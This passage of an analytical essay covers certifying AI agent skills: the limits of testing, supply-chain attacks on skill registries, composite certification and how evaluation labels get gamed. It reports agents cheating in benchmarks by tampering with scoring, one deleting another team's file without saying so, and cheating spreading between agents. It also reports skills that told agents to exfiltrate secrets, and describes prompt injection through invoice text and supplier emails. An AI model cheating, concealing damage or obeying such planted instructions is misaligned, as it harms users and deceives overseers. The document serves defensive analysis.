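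Tracing from behavior back to requirements, to find behavior that serves none, also fails. Almost everything a language model can do, such as writing sonnets or emailing suppliers, serves no requirement of Pay Invoices. Measuring code coverage wouldn't help either, because even a trivial request runs most of the software that operates the model.

The same input may also produce different results. Liu, Wang and colleagues asked a model three times whether each of 12,847 skills was vulnerable, using the setting that is supposed to minimize randomness. The model gave the same verdict all three times for 94.5% of the skills and changed its verdict for the other 5.5%, about 700 skills. When the researchers reworded the question, agreement fell to 91%. A payment agent that was equally inconsistent could pass a test and later fail the same test.

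The remaining option is to run the agent many times and count its failures. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs:

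| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A 1% failure rate would be poor for a skill that handles 20 invoices a day, because the skill would make a mistake about every five days. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Even if one run counted as a flight hour and took a minute, a single computer would need about 5,700 years to complete the 3 billion runs needed to demonstrate that rate. Aircraft manufacturers can't demonstrate it by testing either, so they also rely on evidence about how they built the software. Much of that evidence depends on traceability, which SKILL.md lacks.

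These limits apply only if the test runs resemble real use. Tests on 300 neatly typed invoices reveal little about how the tool handles blurred scans or invoices in Portuguese. The limits don't apply to an attacker, who can keep trying until some wording works and then use it against everyone. The Tier 3 label for Pay Invoices reports 400 failed attacks, which would put the success rate of similar attacks, chosen the same way, below about 0.75%. Because that limit covers only similar attacks, the label should link to a list of those the evaluators tried.

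Testing can still support a useful promise when the runtime limits the damage. If the Pay Invoices skill can pay only listed suppliers, and no more than $2,000 a day, a company might accept a 1% chance of error on each invoice and correct the mistakes at the end of the month. The same test results would be far too weak as evidence for a skill that could empty the account.

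## What a certificate covers after a change or in combination

The Tier 3 label for Pay Invoices records 400 failed attacks on version 2.3 of the skill, in one runtime, with one named model and no other tools installed. Within months, few users will have that exact setup. The publisher may have changed the skill's files, a website the skill reads may have new content, the runtime may have switched to a newer model, and the user may have installed ten more tools.

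### New files and new content

In July 2026, attackers turned popular skills malicious after people had begun installing them. The skills were lookalikes of those for two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and the attackers had published them on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the Paperclip lookalikes were harmless when people first installed them, and that the attackers added malicious code on July 11. The altered skills instructed agents to collect cloud passwords, access keys and other secrets and send them to the attackers, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

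By August 2, the family had 1.7 million installations. The number of victims is probably much lower, because one user can account for many installations and some predate the malicious code. An evaluator who examined the skills before July 11 could honestly have found nothing wrong with them.

A skill that fetches content from the internet can also change while its files stay the same. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June demonstration by the security firm AIR in which a harmless skill passed review and its outside content changed later.

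Banning all outside content would be too strict. Suppose the Pay Invoices skill downloads current sales tax rates from a government website to check the total on each invoice. If the evaluator makes the publisher store a fixed copy of the rates inside the skill, the check will give wrong results after the next tax change. But letting the skill download the rates gives whoever controls the website control over part of what the skill does.

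As a compromise, `match.py` could accept only a number between 0 and 30 for each type of goods and never pass text from the website to the model. Someone who hacked the website could then cause a wrong tax calculation but couldn't give the agent new instructions. An evaluator could test that limit once, and it would hold whatever the website later contained.

### A new model

Replacing the model leaves every file in the skill unchanged but can still change what the agent does. Suppose the model used in the evaluation reads Portuguese badly, so the agent asks the user about every Portuguese invoice. The new model reads Portuguese fluently, so the agent pays those invoices without asking. But the agent can also follow any instructions that an attacker has hidden in the Portuguese text, so the skill has a new weakness even though the new model is better by most measures.

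Models can behave very differently in the same situation. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios of ordinary work and records how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

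Models from one company can differ too. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although their dates in the tracker are only six days apart. We can't predict from these rates how either model would handle Pay Invoices, because the scenarios don't test that skill. But a model that often ignores limits in other work may also ignore a line in SKILL.md that forbids paying without approval.

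A new model sometimes cheats about as often as its predecessor. Britain's AI Security Institute ran three successive OpenAI models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences this small could be due to chance. An evaluator therefore has to test each new model, without assuming that its behavior will change or stay the same.

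### How much evidence survives a change

Aviation has a rule for this problem. DO-330, the standard for programs that help to develop or check aircraft software, distinguishes three cases, which Zietsman summarizes:

| What has changed | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the program's version, environment, requirements, records and qualification level are all the same | Nothing |
| Only the environment | Show that the new environment is equivalent and that the program's requirements still apply |
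| The program itself | Requalify it, after analyzing which of the earlier evidence is still valid |

The applicant, the company that wants to keep relying on the program, bears the burden of proof. If it can't show that a new environment is equivalent, the old qualification lapses. Whether a change matters depends on whether it affects the connection between the program's output and the safety objectives that depend on it, not on the size of the change.

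Under Common Criteria, a certifier can cover a minor change to a certified product in a maintenance report, but a significant update requires further evaluation, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). Certificates are normally valid for five years. If the publisher of the Pay Invoices skill updated it every week and the runtime's developer replaced the model every four months, there would be about 260 versions of the skill and 15 models in that time.

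Under DO-330, each weekly update would be a change to the program itself. Under Common Criteria, many updates might qualify as minor, but somebody would have to decide which ones. This decision is often easy for a script, because a reviewer can see that renaming a variable in `match.py` doesn't affect payments. It is much harder for English instructions. Changing "Ask before paying" to "Ask before paying if anything looks unusual" adds only four words, but it could stop the agent from asking about most payments. Since nobody can trace a sentence in SKILL.md to everything it affects, it is safest to repeat all the tests whenever the instructions change.

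A new model would be a change of environment under DO-330 if the model is outside the evaluation boundary. Under Common Criteria, it would take the skill out of its evaluated configuration. In practice, repeating the attacks would be the only way to show that the new model is equivalent.

It isn't obvious who should do this. The skill's publisher doesn't choose the model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the skill. The runtime's developer is in the best position, because it knows when the model will change and could run the stored tests for every certified skill before switching. Users could keep the old model until the tests finished, if its provider still offered it.

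Not all the evidence for Pay Invoices would have to be replaced each time:

| Change | Independent reading | Attacks | Proof about `match.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file in the skill | Repeat for that file and whatever uses it | Repeat | Repeat if `match.py` or a library it uses has changed |
| Content the skill fetches | Still valid for the files, but doesn't cover the content | Repeat, unless the script accepts only harmless kinds of data | Still valid if it covers every possible input |
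| The model | Still valid for scripts, doubtful for instructions | Repeat | Still valid |
| Another tool beside it | Still valid for the skill alone | Repeat with both tools | Still valid if the other tool can't alter the script |

Developers could therefore keep evidence valid for longer by moving important rules out of SKILL.md and into code. If `match.py` blocks a payment when the invoice matches no supplier, and the runtime allows payments only through that script, a new model can't bypass the check.

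Another way to reduce the work is to agree on some changes in advance. Zietsman describes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scheme in which the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI lists the types of changes it expects to make, and the performance limits beyond which it must apply again. A similar plan for Pay Invoices might allow weekly additions to a list of common misspellings of suppliers' names, but no changes to the instructions, scripts or manifest. Even those additions would need care, because a malicious publisher could add a fraudster's company as a "misspelling" of a real supplier.

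### Fixed versions, expiry dates and revocation

A label can identify the version it covers with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Metere ties a skill's verification level to the hash of the version that passed the tests, so any edit cancels the level. Under this rule, the skills on skills.sh would have lost their levels when attackers altered them on July 11, even if nobody had yet noticed the malware.

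The hash has to cover everything that runs. If `match.py` downloads the latest version of a PDF library every time it starts, the code that runs can change while the skill's hash stays the same.

A certificate applies to one version of a skill, so when someone finds a vulnerability in that version, users have to choose between a certified version that is known to be vulnerable and a repaired version that has no certificate. Janovsky and colleagues point out that this makes the usual advice for software, to update vulnerable components, hard to follow with certified products.

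Metere adds a version number that can only increase. Once a runtime has encountered a newer version of a skill, it rejects older ones, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. But this would complicate a repair like the one for the Airbus A320, in which airlines went back to the previous software. The publisher would have to reissue the old files under a new number. Because the number is part of the manifest, the hash would change, and the skill would need approval again even though its code had already passed.

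Metere's ban on changing a skill during a session prevents an agent from loading different instructions halfway through a batch of payments, but it also delays security fixes until the next session. For an agent that runs continuously, the wait could last weeks unless someone interrupts the agent.

Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody reports, such as new attacks. Five years would be far too long for an agent tool, but with a short period, a sound payroll skill could lose its label on payday. When a label expires, the runtime could ask a human to approve each payment instead of blocking the skill. Zietsman suggests that a document governing an AI system should state both an expiry date and the events that end its validity. For Pay Invoices, those events should include a change of model.

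Revocation withdraws a label before it expires, but it works only if notice reaches the computers where the tool is installed. After Zenity's report, Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand.

A later campaign was even harder to clean up. Attackers had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a Windows trojan since July 2026. The original account was gone by late November, but AIR still found the malicious skills in 487 public repositories, 413 of which were copies of other repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one copy was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

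It would be safer for a runtime to grant sensitive permissions only to skills whose hashes are on a current list of approved versions than to block known malicious hashes, because an attacker could evade the block by changing one character in each copy. The runtime would have to check the approved list regularly. If it couldn't reach the list, it would have to either stop legitimate work, such as a payroll run, or continue without knowing whether the skill was still approved.

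Revocation mid-session is also awkward. Metere thinks a runtime should remove a skill at the next permission check if its signer has lost authority, rather than let it finish, but lists the details as an open problem. Stopping a payroll skill after it has paid half the staff could also do some damage, so the runtime would need to record which payments remained.

### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

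An evaluator can correctly verify every claim about two tools and still miss a danger that arises when a user installs both. Suppose a user adds Supplier Inbox, a skill that reads emails from companies and saves their bank details in `/suppliers.csv`. Its manifest lets it read email and edit that file, but not make payments. The other tool, Pay Invoices, can pay only suppliers listed in the file and can't edit it.

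If a stranger sends an email that introduces a new supplier, followed by an invoice for $400, Supplier Inbox adds the supplier and Pay Invoices pays the bill. Neither skill exceeds its manifest. The limit of $2,000 a day still applies, but the list of suppliers no longer protects the user, because a stranger can add a name to it.

The Pay Invoices label specifies "no other tools", so it stopped applying when the user installed Supplier Inbox. The label is accurate but not very useful, since most people want their agents to have several tools. Testing each combination separately isn't practical, because twenty tools form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets.

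Few studies directly measure skills that become unsafe when combined, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a related effect among agents. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the example they saw.

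Agents in these experiments influenced one another through text, and one skill's output can affect an agent's use of another skill in the same way. The effect may be much weaker for skills, because an agent is more likely to imitate a teammate's solution to the same problem than a table of suppliers. Even so, the gap between 2% and 44% is a reason not to judge a skill only by how an agent behaves when nothing else is in its context.

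### Certificates that rest on other certificates

Smart cards are the main example of certified products built from other certified products. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory usually examines the chip first and then the program that runs on it. The program's developer has to prove only that the program uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires, without proving again that the chip is secure. Agent tools could be certified similarly, with the runtime first and each skill afterward.

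In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues studied how much certified products depend on one another. Their software searched the public documents of 5,394 products for other products' certificate numbers. They read 400 of the 2,712 references by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into reused components and earlier versions of the same product. The classifier's error rate was about 10%.

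About 62% of smart-card products reused a component from another certified product or part of its evaluation, compared with under 3% of other products. In November 2023, the ten most influential components affected 23% of smart cards with valid certificates. The most influential product in the collection was an Infineon chip that contained the library vulnerable to ROCA. Another 77 products depended on the chip, directly or through other products.

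As with the Atmel toolbox, a reference to a flawed component doesn't prove that a product uses the faulty function. To estimate the risk, the researchers read 245 references to widely used components and found that 69% came from products that contained the whole component. They left out the largest group of connected products, with 707 members, because it was too big to analyze by hand. Components with more dependents tended to have slightly higher EALs. That is sensible, but it means that a mistake in one of the most trusted components can also affect the most products.

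Composite products can also rely on old or expired certificates. The German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest part of a composite product every 18 months. In the study, about 1% of the Dutch smart-card references and 23% of the German ones broke this rule, although some new evaluations may not have been published. The study also found 14 products that relied on a component whose certificate was no longer active when the product received its own. One of these components, a smart card, had been in the archive for almost three years. After a component's certificate ended, active products continued to depend on it for more than a year on average.

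Finding this out took a research project because the links between certificates were recorded in documents written for human readers. A label for an agent tool could instead list the hash and tier of every component in a form that the runtime can check. If a PDF library lost its tier, every skill that used it could then lose its own tier the same day. Such revocations would also cause sudden, widespread failures, so a library with thousands of dependents would need especially close examination before it received a tier.

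### How IBM used levels to limit programs

A composite certificate still doesn't establish what one program may do to another. IBM began working on this problem in 1998 with Caernarvon, an operating system that let smart cards already in use download programs. On many earlier cards, a running program controlled the whole chip, and faulty programs sometimes overwrote each other's data. Caernarvon treated every downloaded program as potentially hostile.

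*The Caernarvon Secure Embedded Operating System* (Toll, Karger and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that used a program's Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) to decide what the program could access. Each program and file had an integrity level from 0 to 7. Levels 1 to 7 were reserved for items with a Common Criteria evaluation and matched their EALs, while all other items were at 0. The certifier signed each evaluated program, so a developer couldn't claim a higher level than the program had earned.

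The rules appear in an earlier paper by Karger, Austel and Toll (2000), *Using a Mandatory Secrecy and Integrity Policy on Smart Cards*. This is how they would apply to a program evaluated at EAL4:

| Action | Item at level 2 | Item at level 4 | Item at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Call another program's code | No | Yes | Yes |

A program therefore couldn't damage data more trustworthy than itself, or rely on data or code less trustworthy than itself. It could start a less trusted program separately, but that program would run at the level in its own certificate, not at the caller's level.

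Useful programs often have to read untrusted data, so the rules allowed exceptions. An evaluator could approve a program specifically to read data at a low level, check it and write the result at a higher one. The paper calls this "sanitization". The certifier's signature specified the range of levels across which the program could do this.

Other parties could also set a minimum level. In one of the paper's examples, a shop's payment terminal will not communicate with an electronic purse whose program was evaluated at too low a level. A separate set of secrecy labels protects private data. Two rival hotel chains can each share loyalty points with an airline's program on the same card, but neither can read the other's records, even if one has planted malicious code in its rival's program.

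With these rules, the runtime would have exposed the problem with Supplier Inbox without anyone testing the two skills together. Emails from strangers would be at level 0, and the list of approved suppliers might be at level 3. Supplier Inbox couldn't change the list if it ran at level 0, and couldn't read the emails if it ran at level 3. It would work only if an evaluator approved it for turning emails into approved suppliers, and the evaluator would then have to ask how it checks that a supplier is real.

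Evaluators could also assess each trusted program on Caernarvon separately, because the program's security depended only on the operating system. For agent tools, the same approach could replace a million tests of combinations with one evaluation for each tool and a very demanding one for the runtime.

A program with a narrow Security Target could still receive a high EAL, and on Caernarvon it would get the access that went with that level.

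The language model is a bigger obstacle because it reads strangers' emails and the supplier list in the same context, then decides what to do. Under Caernarvon's rules, it would need approval to turn untrusted text into trusted actions, and no evaluator can yet justify that approval for every email an attacker might write. The runtime could instead use one agent to read the email and another to make payments, with a small script between them that passes on only an amount and a supplier's number. This would be safer but less flexible, because the agent making payments could no longer read a supplier's explanation of an unusual bill.

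Building such a foundation also took a lot of work. IBM designed the Caernarvon operating system for EAL7 and worked with five other organizations. Toll, Weber and colleagues report in *Tooling in Support of Common Criteria Evaluation* (2007) that the system had about 47,000 executable statements, which is small for an operating system. Coding was only one of six roughly equal parts of the planned work, alongside design, testing, documentation, mathematical modeling and the search for vulnerabilities.

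The cryptographic library of Caernarvon, IBM's operating system for smart cards, received a certificate at EAL5+. By the end of 2007 the project was inactive, and IBM had not released the complete operating system as a product. Caernarvon ran only one program at a time because smart cards had too little memory for more, whereas an agent may read the output of ten tools before it makes a payment.

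## Independence of evaluators and the gaming of labels

According to its Tier 3 label, Pay Invoices withstood 400 attacks, but users have to trust that an evaluator really tried them. If the publisher chose and paid the evaluator, both profit from a good result.

### Why labels should work, and how they can backfire

The economic argument for labels runs as follows:

1. Buyers can't judge the quality of a tool themselves.
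2. A label tells them something about its quality.
3. Honest publishers can earn the label more cheaply than dishonest ones.
4. Therefore honest publishers get the label, dishonest ones don't, and buyers can tell them apart.

Premise 1 is mostly true of agent tools, but that also makes bad labels harder to expose. If a labeled skill secretly copies its users' invoices, most of those users will never find out, so the label will keep its good reputation.

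Premise 2 fails if the certifier knows no more than the buyer, for example because it relies on publishers' descriptions of their own tools. It also fails if an agent chooses the tool and no human looks at the label.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A publisher will apply for a label if it is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose the fee is $200. A hobbyist who gives a skill away might gain $50 in donations from the label, while a thief might gain $5,000 from stolen passwords, so only the thief would apply.

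An examination raises the thief's costs. If it catches 90% of malicious skills and the thief can reapply under a new name, the thief will need ten attempts on average to get one through. At $200 per attempt, that costs $2,000, so the theft still pays. If the examination catches 99%, the average cost rises to $20,000 and the thief should give up.

Even with a fairly good examination, labeled skills can be riskier than unlabeled ones, because not every publisher applies. Suppose a marketplace has 950 honest skills and 50 malicious ones. All 50 malicious publishers apply, and the laboratory wrongly passes 40 of them. Only 380 honest publishers apply, and they all pass. Of the 420 labeled skills, 9.5% are malicious, compared with 5% of the whole marketplace. Only 10 of the 580 unlabeled skills are malicious, so users would be safer choosing one of those.

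Economists call this adverse selection: the people keenest to get something are the ones who ought not to have it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to work out when a label is informative:

P(honest | label) = P(honest) × P(label | honest) ÷ P(label)

The label should raise a buyer's confidence only if the last two terms together come to more than 1. That happens only if:

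P(label | honest) > P(label | dishonest)

In the example, these probabilities are 40% and 80%, so the label is a warning sign.

### The TRUSTe privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically, to find out which sites deserved trust. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs it found and check for spyware.

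| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In Edelman's test, certified sites were more than twice as likely as uncertified ones to be untrustworthy. Only 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and signing up for them led to 485 emails a week.

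The comparison has weaknesses. SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were about privacy, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Complex sites have more ways to fail automated tests, but when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the seal's association with untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

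TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because certification can improve every site that earns a seal and still attract sites that were worse than average to begin with.

Edelman also looked at lists of past members. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so reputable early members build up trust that worse sites can later exploit. But Edelman judged past members by their more recent behavior, and the worst early members may have closed by then.

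TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. It revoked only two certifications in its first ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything.

A competing seal program, BBBOnLine Privacy, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The program had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

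In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member each year, but the agency alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 per skipped review. The FTC (2015) made the settlement final the following March, prohibiting TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

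Consumer groups called TRUSTe's payment "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. If it was only a portion, TRUSTe may still have profited from skipping the reviews.

### Six ways to game a label

A publisher can choose a lenient laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) contrasts today's schemes with the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense, which recommended that the authority responsible for a computer system have its own experts test it. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself under the "Orange Book", a forerunner of Common Criteria. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and so has a reason to look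 for one that tests less strictly.

The certifier is supposed to prevent this by reviewing the laboratory's work, and a bad laboratory can lose its license. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its license. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business because of those standards.

Government evaluators alone wouldn't be enough. At a National Academies workshop, one panelist said of products rated C2 under the Orange Book, "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

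Another tactic is to narrow what the evaluation covers. Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module, to guard cryptographic keys. The module had protections that included X-ray detectors, and it reached the highest level of FIPS 140, an American standard for such equipment. But the evaluation left out the software that controlled how keys could leave the module.

That software wouldn't export a strong 112-bit key encrypted with only a weak 56-bit key. But a 112-bit key is made of two 56-bit halves, so an attacker could have the module generate two 56-bit keys and find their values by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The attacker could then join them into a 112-bit key, have the module export its other keys encrypted with it, and read them all. None of this would trigger the module's X-ray detectors.

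A developer who understates a hazard needs less evidence. In one documented case, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS on the 737 MAX too low, as "major", though this does not prove that anyone chose the rating to save work.

A laboratory can also write its evidence after it has agreed on the verdict. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had probably made up their readings.

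Vendors may advertise an evaluation that is still under way, even though the product could still fail. In a related case, a licensed laboratory evaluated the Ingenico i3300, the payment terminal that researchers tapped with a paperclip, but no official certifier was ever involved to check the laboratory's work. Murdoch and colleagues couldn't find out which laboratory it was, and their request for the report was refused.

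APACS, a British banking body, also described terminals such as the i3300 as "Common Criteria evaluated" under its own approval scheme. It was careful not to say "certified", but vendors advertised their terminals as certified anyway. GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, seemed uninterested in stopping them.

It is even easier to claim an unearned badge on a skill marketplace. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that anyone can describe their own skill as "verified" or "official", and that it is up to each marketplace to prevent this.

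### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, although the audit system already had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them into a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

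- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants in the old system paid 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

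Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of the readings checked as within the legal limit, and many of the figures they reported were suspiciously just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but auditors reported that only 7% did.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character.

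Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

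Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. They think the parts reinforce one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them.

A pollution reading is also easier to check than a security evaluation, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later. If a second laboratory finds a backdoor that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky. It would be fairer to compare how many planted backdoors each laboratory finds.

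Another difference is that publishers of agent tools can avoid a strict evaluator without risking a penalty, by moving to a marketplace with an easier label. Gujarat's plants risked a penalty if they didn't submit an audit, yet about 30% of those in the new system submitted none in each year, some of them knowingly taking the risk.

### The labels on agent tools today

The skills.sh registry already shows audit results for its skills. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, provide automated audits of more than 60,000 skills so that developers can "use skills with confidence". The registry hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results. Its *Terms of use*, however, state that the site can't guarantee the safety or security of any skill and that users should review the source themselves.

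An audit's labels can be confusing without the explanation behind them. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentaudit-skill* (2026), an audit of a skill that checks software packages, shows "Pass" and "SAFE", dated March 7, 2026, beside tags for remote code execution, prompt injection and data exfiltration. According to the explanation further down, the skill installs itself by downloading and running a script from its author's repository, tells the agent that its security rules override all other instructions, and uploads its audit reports to a public website. These may be reasonable things for a security tool to do, but a user who reads only "SAFE" won't know about them, and one who reads only the tags may think the skill is malware.

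A skill with no tags can mislead in another way. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *airworthiness-certification-engineer* (2026) gives a "SAFE" rating to a skill that advises on certifying aircraft, including under DO-178C. The audit found no scripts or downloads that could endanger the user's computer or data, but it didn't assess whether the advice was correct, which matters most to anyone who uses it to build an aircraft.

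The date is useful, but neither audit page gives a version number or hash, so a user can't tell from the page whether the skill has changed since the audit. Even an unchanged skill may run new code. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026) describes a skill that downloads Socket's latest program each time it runs. Socket is one of the registry's three auditors, so one auditor passed another's product. The audit reported an access key in the skill, which it described as a public demonstration key, and nothing suggests favoritism. But a marketplace that wanted independent audits would choose auditors with no business connection to the publisher.

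Anthropic's directory of connectors (MCP servers that work with Claude) has two main labels for third-party tools. Anthropic's *Connector verification* reports that "Community" connectors get automated checks but no in-depth review, while "Verified" ones are reviewed for quality and security. One version of Anthropic's guide to the directory adds reliability and compatibility, and another warns that "Verification isn't a security audit." These statements are compatible, since a reviewer can consider security without doing a full audit, but a user who saw only one of them would understand the label differently depending on which one it was.

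Anthropic explains that once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as any other connector's. The label therefore describes how much review the connector had and does not limit what its tools can do.

| Label | What it claims | What a user is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" and "SAFE" on skills.sh | An automated audit on that date judged the risk acceptable | The skill is safe today and gives good advice |
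| "Verified" in Anthropic's directory | Anthropic reviewed the connector | Anthropic has ruled out security flaws |
| "Community" in Anthropic's directory | The connector passed automated checks | It has less access than a verified connector |
| "Official" in a skill's own description | The publisher wrote the word "official" | A company or marketplace has approved it |

Businesses can read too much into labels too. Tallyfy's *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory* tells developers that acceptance into the directory confers "verified by Anthropic" status. According to Anthropic, the directory also includes Community connectors, which don't have that status. A developer who followed Tallyfy's advice could therefore unintentionally claim a status their connector doesn't have.

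### Grading independence itself

A label could also show how independent the evaluator was. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, does this for AI agents at banks and similar firms. Its top two grades, "validated" (Level 2) and "verified" (Level 3), use the same tests and differ only in who runs them. The firm runs them itself for Level 2, and a qualified outsider runs them for Level 3.

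The draft also makes it harder to hide a weak area. A firm's claim has four parts: how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Each part gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the agent's headline level, so a firm can't pay an outsider to test the easiest part and advertise the whole agent as Level 3.

Another rule counters understated hazards. If a firm says that a human approves every important action, but the logs show that the human approves everything automatically, the draft classes the agent as more autonomous. An evaluator can test for this by inserting harmless but incorrect proposals among those the human reviews, counting how many the human rejects, and blocking the rest before they take effect.

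The draft leaves open who would qualify as independent and what the rules on conflicts of interest should be. If the firm could choose and pay its assessor, Level 3 would have the same problem as a Common Criteria laboratory. It would be more informative to print the arrangement on the label:

```
Evaluator     Example Labs
Chosen by     The marketplace, at random
Paid by       A common fund, at a fixed rate
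Report        Public, with earlier failed attempts
```

### Which remedies would help

Random assignment of evaluators has the best evidence behind it, provided that they are also paid adequately and their work is checked. A marketplace could charge publishers of similar tools the same fee and pick a laboratory at random from a list. The fee would have to rise with the size of the tool, or laboratories would skimp on evaluating large ones. The marketplace would also need oversight, because strict evaluation could shrink its catalog and reduce its revenue. Publishers could still look for a lenient marketplace, so the arrangement would work best if runtime makers recognized only labels issued this way.

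Published reports would let outsiders see what an evaluator did. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed payments, but withheld the evaluation reports, so the customer's expert couldn't look for gaps in the evaluation. An agent's user could face the same problem when disputing a payment made by a certified skill. Reports should include failed evaluations, since otherwise a publisher could fail at four laboratories and show only the pass from the fifth. Attackers would also read the reports, so an evaluator might delay publishing the details of an unfixed flaw.

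Liability would give certifiers a reason to say no. TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused one, and its terms told users not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggests that a certifier should be liable if it falls below a reasonable standard of care. But a court would struggle to decide whether a competent laboratory should have found a flaw like ROCA. It is easier to establish that a laboratory skipped a test it had promised to do. For that kind of cheating, the penalty has to satisfy:

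chance of being caught × penalty > money saved by skipping the work

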